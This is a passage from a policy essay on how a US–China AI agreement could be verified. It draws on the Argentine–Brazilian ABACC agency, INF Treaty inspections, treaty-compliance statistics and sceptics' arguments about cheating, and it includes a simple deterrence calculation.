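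For inspectors, then, the United States and China call for the same treatment. They should use both countries' accounts and take neither on trust.

### Argentina and Brazil's joint agency

Two rivals could also inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil do this with nuclear material through the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both countries had pursued sensitive nuclear technology under military governments, outside full international safeguards. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, the two presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 their governments founded ABACC.

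Argentine and Brazilian inspectors visit each other's nuclear plants for ABACC, the two countries' joint agency. Each government appoints two members of the four-person commission that runs it. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear organisations and join ABACC for particular missions. The inspections are therefore done by people who understand the technology and whose country has the most to lose if the neighbour cheats.

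Each country in ABACC still has a national authority, which collects the operators' figures and sends them to ABACC. Under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994, the IAEA coordinates its inspections with ABACC but draws its own conclusions, so it does not have to rely on the two countries having checked each other properly.

Arguments about secrecy continued despite mutual inspection. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels to protect their design. The IAEA eventually agreed to inspect the surrounding equipment without seeing the centrifuges.

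An American–Chinese version of ABACC, the Argentine–Brazilian nuclear inspection agency, would be much harder to set up. Argentina and Brazil were already becoming friendlier when they created ABACC, and neither had a nuclear weapon to give up. An American AI company would fear letting Chinese engineers into its data centre because they would be experts from its main rivals, and Chinese companies would fear American engineers for the same reason. Mutual inspection would therefore suit counting chips at a site's perimeter better than reviewing training code. A third party like the IAEA would also be harder to find, since each government might suspect it of favouring the other.

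### What earlier treaties accepted

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other with far less trust than Argentina and Brazil had. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, watching the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles but, according to Scher and colleagues, could not enter the factories. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly measure its electricity, heat and network traffic, though they would learn much less about what its chips were doing.

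Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked at how common such arrangements are. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms-control treaties dated 1959 to 2015. In two-state treaties, the parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the mechanisms. International organisations did the inspecting under 4.9 per cent (3 of 61), compared with 47.4 per cent (18 of 38) in treaties with more members.

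The numbers come from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and several mechanisms can come from one treaty, so they are only a rough guide. They still suggest that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably use American and Chinese inspectors. ABACC is unusual because two states created an organisation to carry out inspections. A treaty with dozens of members would have a greater need for an inspectorate, since hundreds of separate mutual inspections would be hard to organise.

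States have also agreed to let each other spy, within limits. The database has ten clauses against interfering with the other side's satellites and similar equipment, and seven against deliberate concealment, all in treaties between two states. The MIRI draft would extend both promises to every member, which would be new. This extension would help with hidden data centres, where a national authority is least useful.

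International organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new AI inspectorate that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, then send inspectors to investigate anything unusual. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a powerful state or its allies. Neither treaty draft has such a trigger.

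An international inspectorate might have trouble finding staff. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn an estimated $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. National authorities would face a similar gap. Even an honest authority would soon have trouble checking companies' figures if it lost its best people to the companies it oversees.

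### The case against any AI agreement

Some sceptics think the choice of counterpart is a distraction because no agreement could work. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, arguing that it is behind in AI and would gain by slowing everyone else down. They point to Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and to the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also say that a cheating state can learn more from such treaties than an honest one. They argue that the United States should instead keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries and develop AI as fast as it can.

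Wagman (2026), who used to chair FATF's Risk Group, accepts in the Fortune article *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman argues that the aim should be to make cheating so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that each side prefers to comply. Governments could agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in AI systems' share of AI research or an unusual increase in computing power, and on which work they would slow down or pause in response.

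A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let G be what a government gains if it cheats undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating does not pay on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain is 5 and the loss is 10, inspectors need to catch slightly more than one cheat in three. If secret training would give a decisive military lead, raising the gain to 100, they would need to catch more than 90 per cent. If nobody punishes violations, the loss is zero and no inspectorate can deter cheating.

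By Dodge and Hochberg's own account, other governments knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act, so neither better inspectors nor a better counterpart in Berlin would have helped. This is the strongest part of their argument, because a national authority can raise the chance of detection but can't control how other states respond.

The INF Treaty partly supports both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. Long after inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. An agreement can evidently achieve a lot before it fails, though a few years of secret AI training might do more damage than a few years of secret missile production.

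Dodge and Hochberg's own plan also needs information about chips. They want strict controls even on chips already in use around the world, and complain that smugglers and cloud customers get around current rules. A government that could enforce those controls would know much about where the chips were, which would make the chip-counting part of an agreement easier to verify.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, takes a middle position. It expects the most important decisions to be made within the United States and China, with each country reducing risks for its own security regardless of what the other does. Talks between them could still make systems safer and show each side what precautions the other takes.

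A country could start a chip register on the same basis, to catch smugglers or find out who was training the largest models. There is some demand for this kind of preparation. According to the IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If the two governments later reached an agreement, inspectors would have more to check in a country with several years of chip records than in one that began counting when the treaty took effect.
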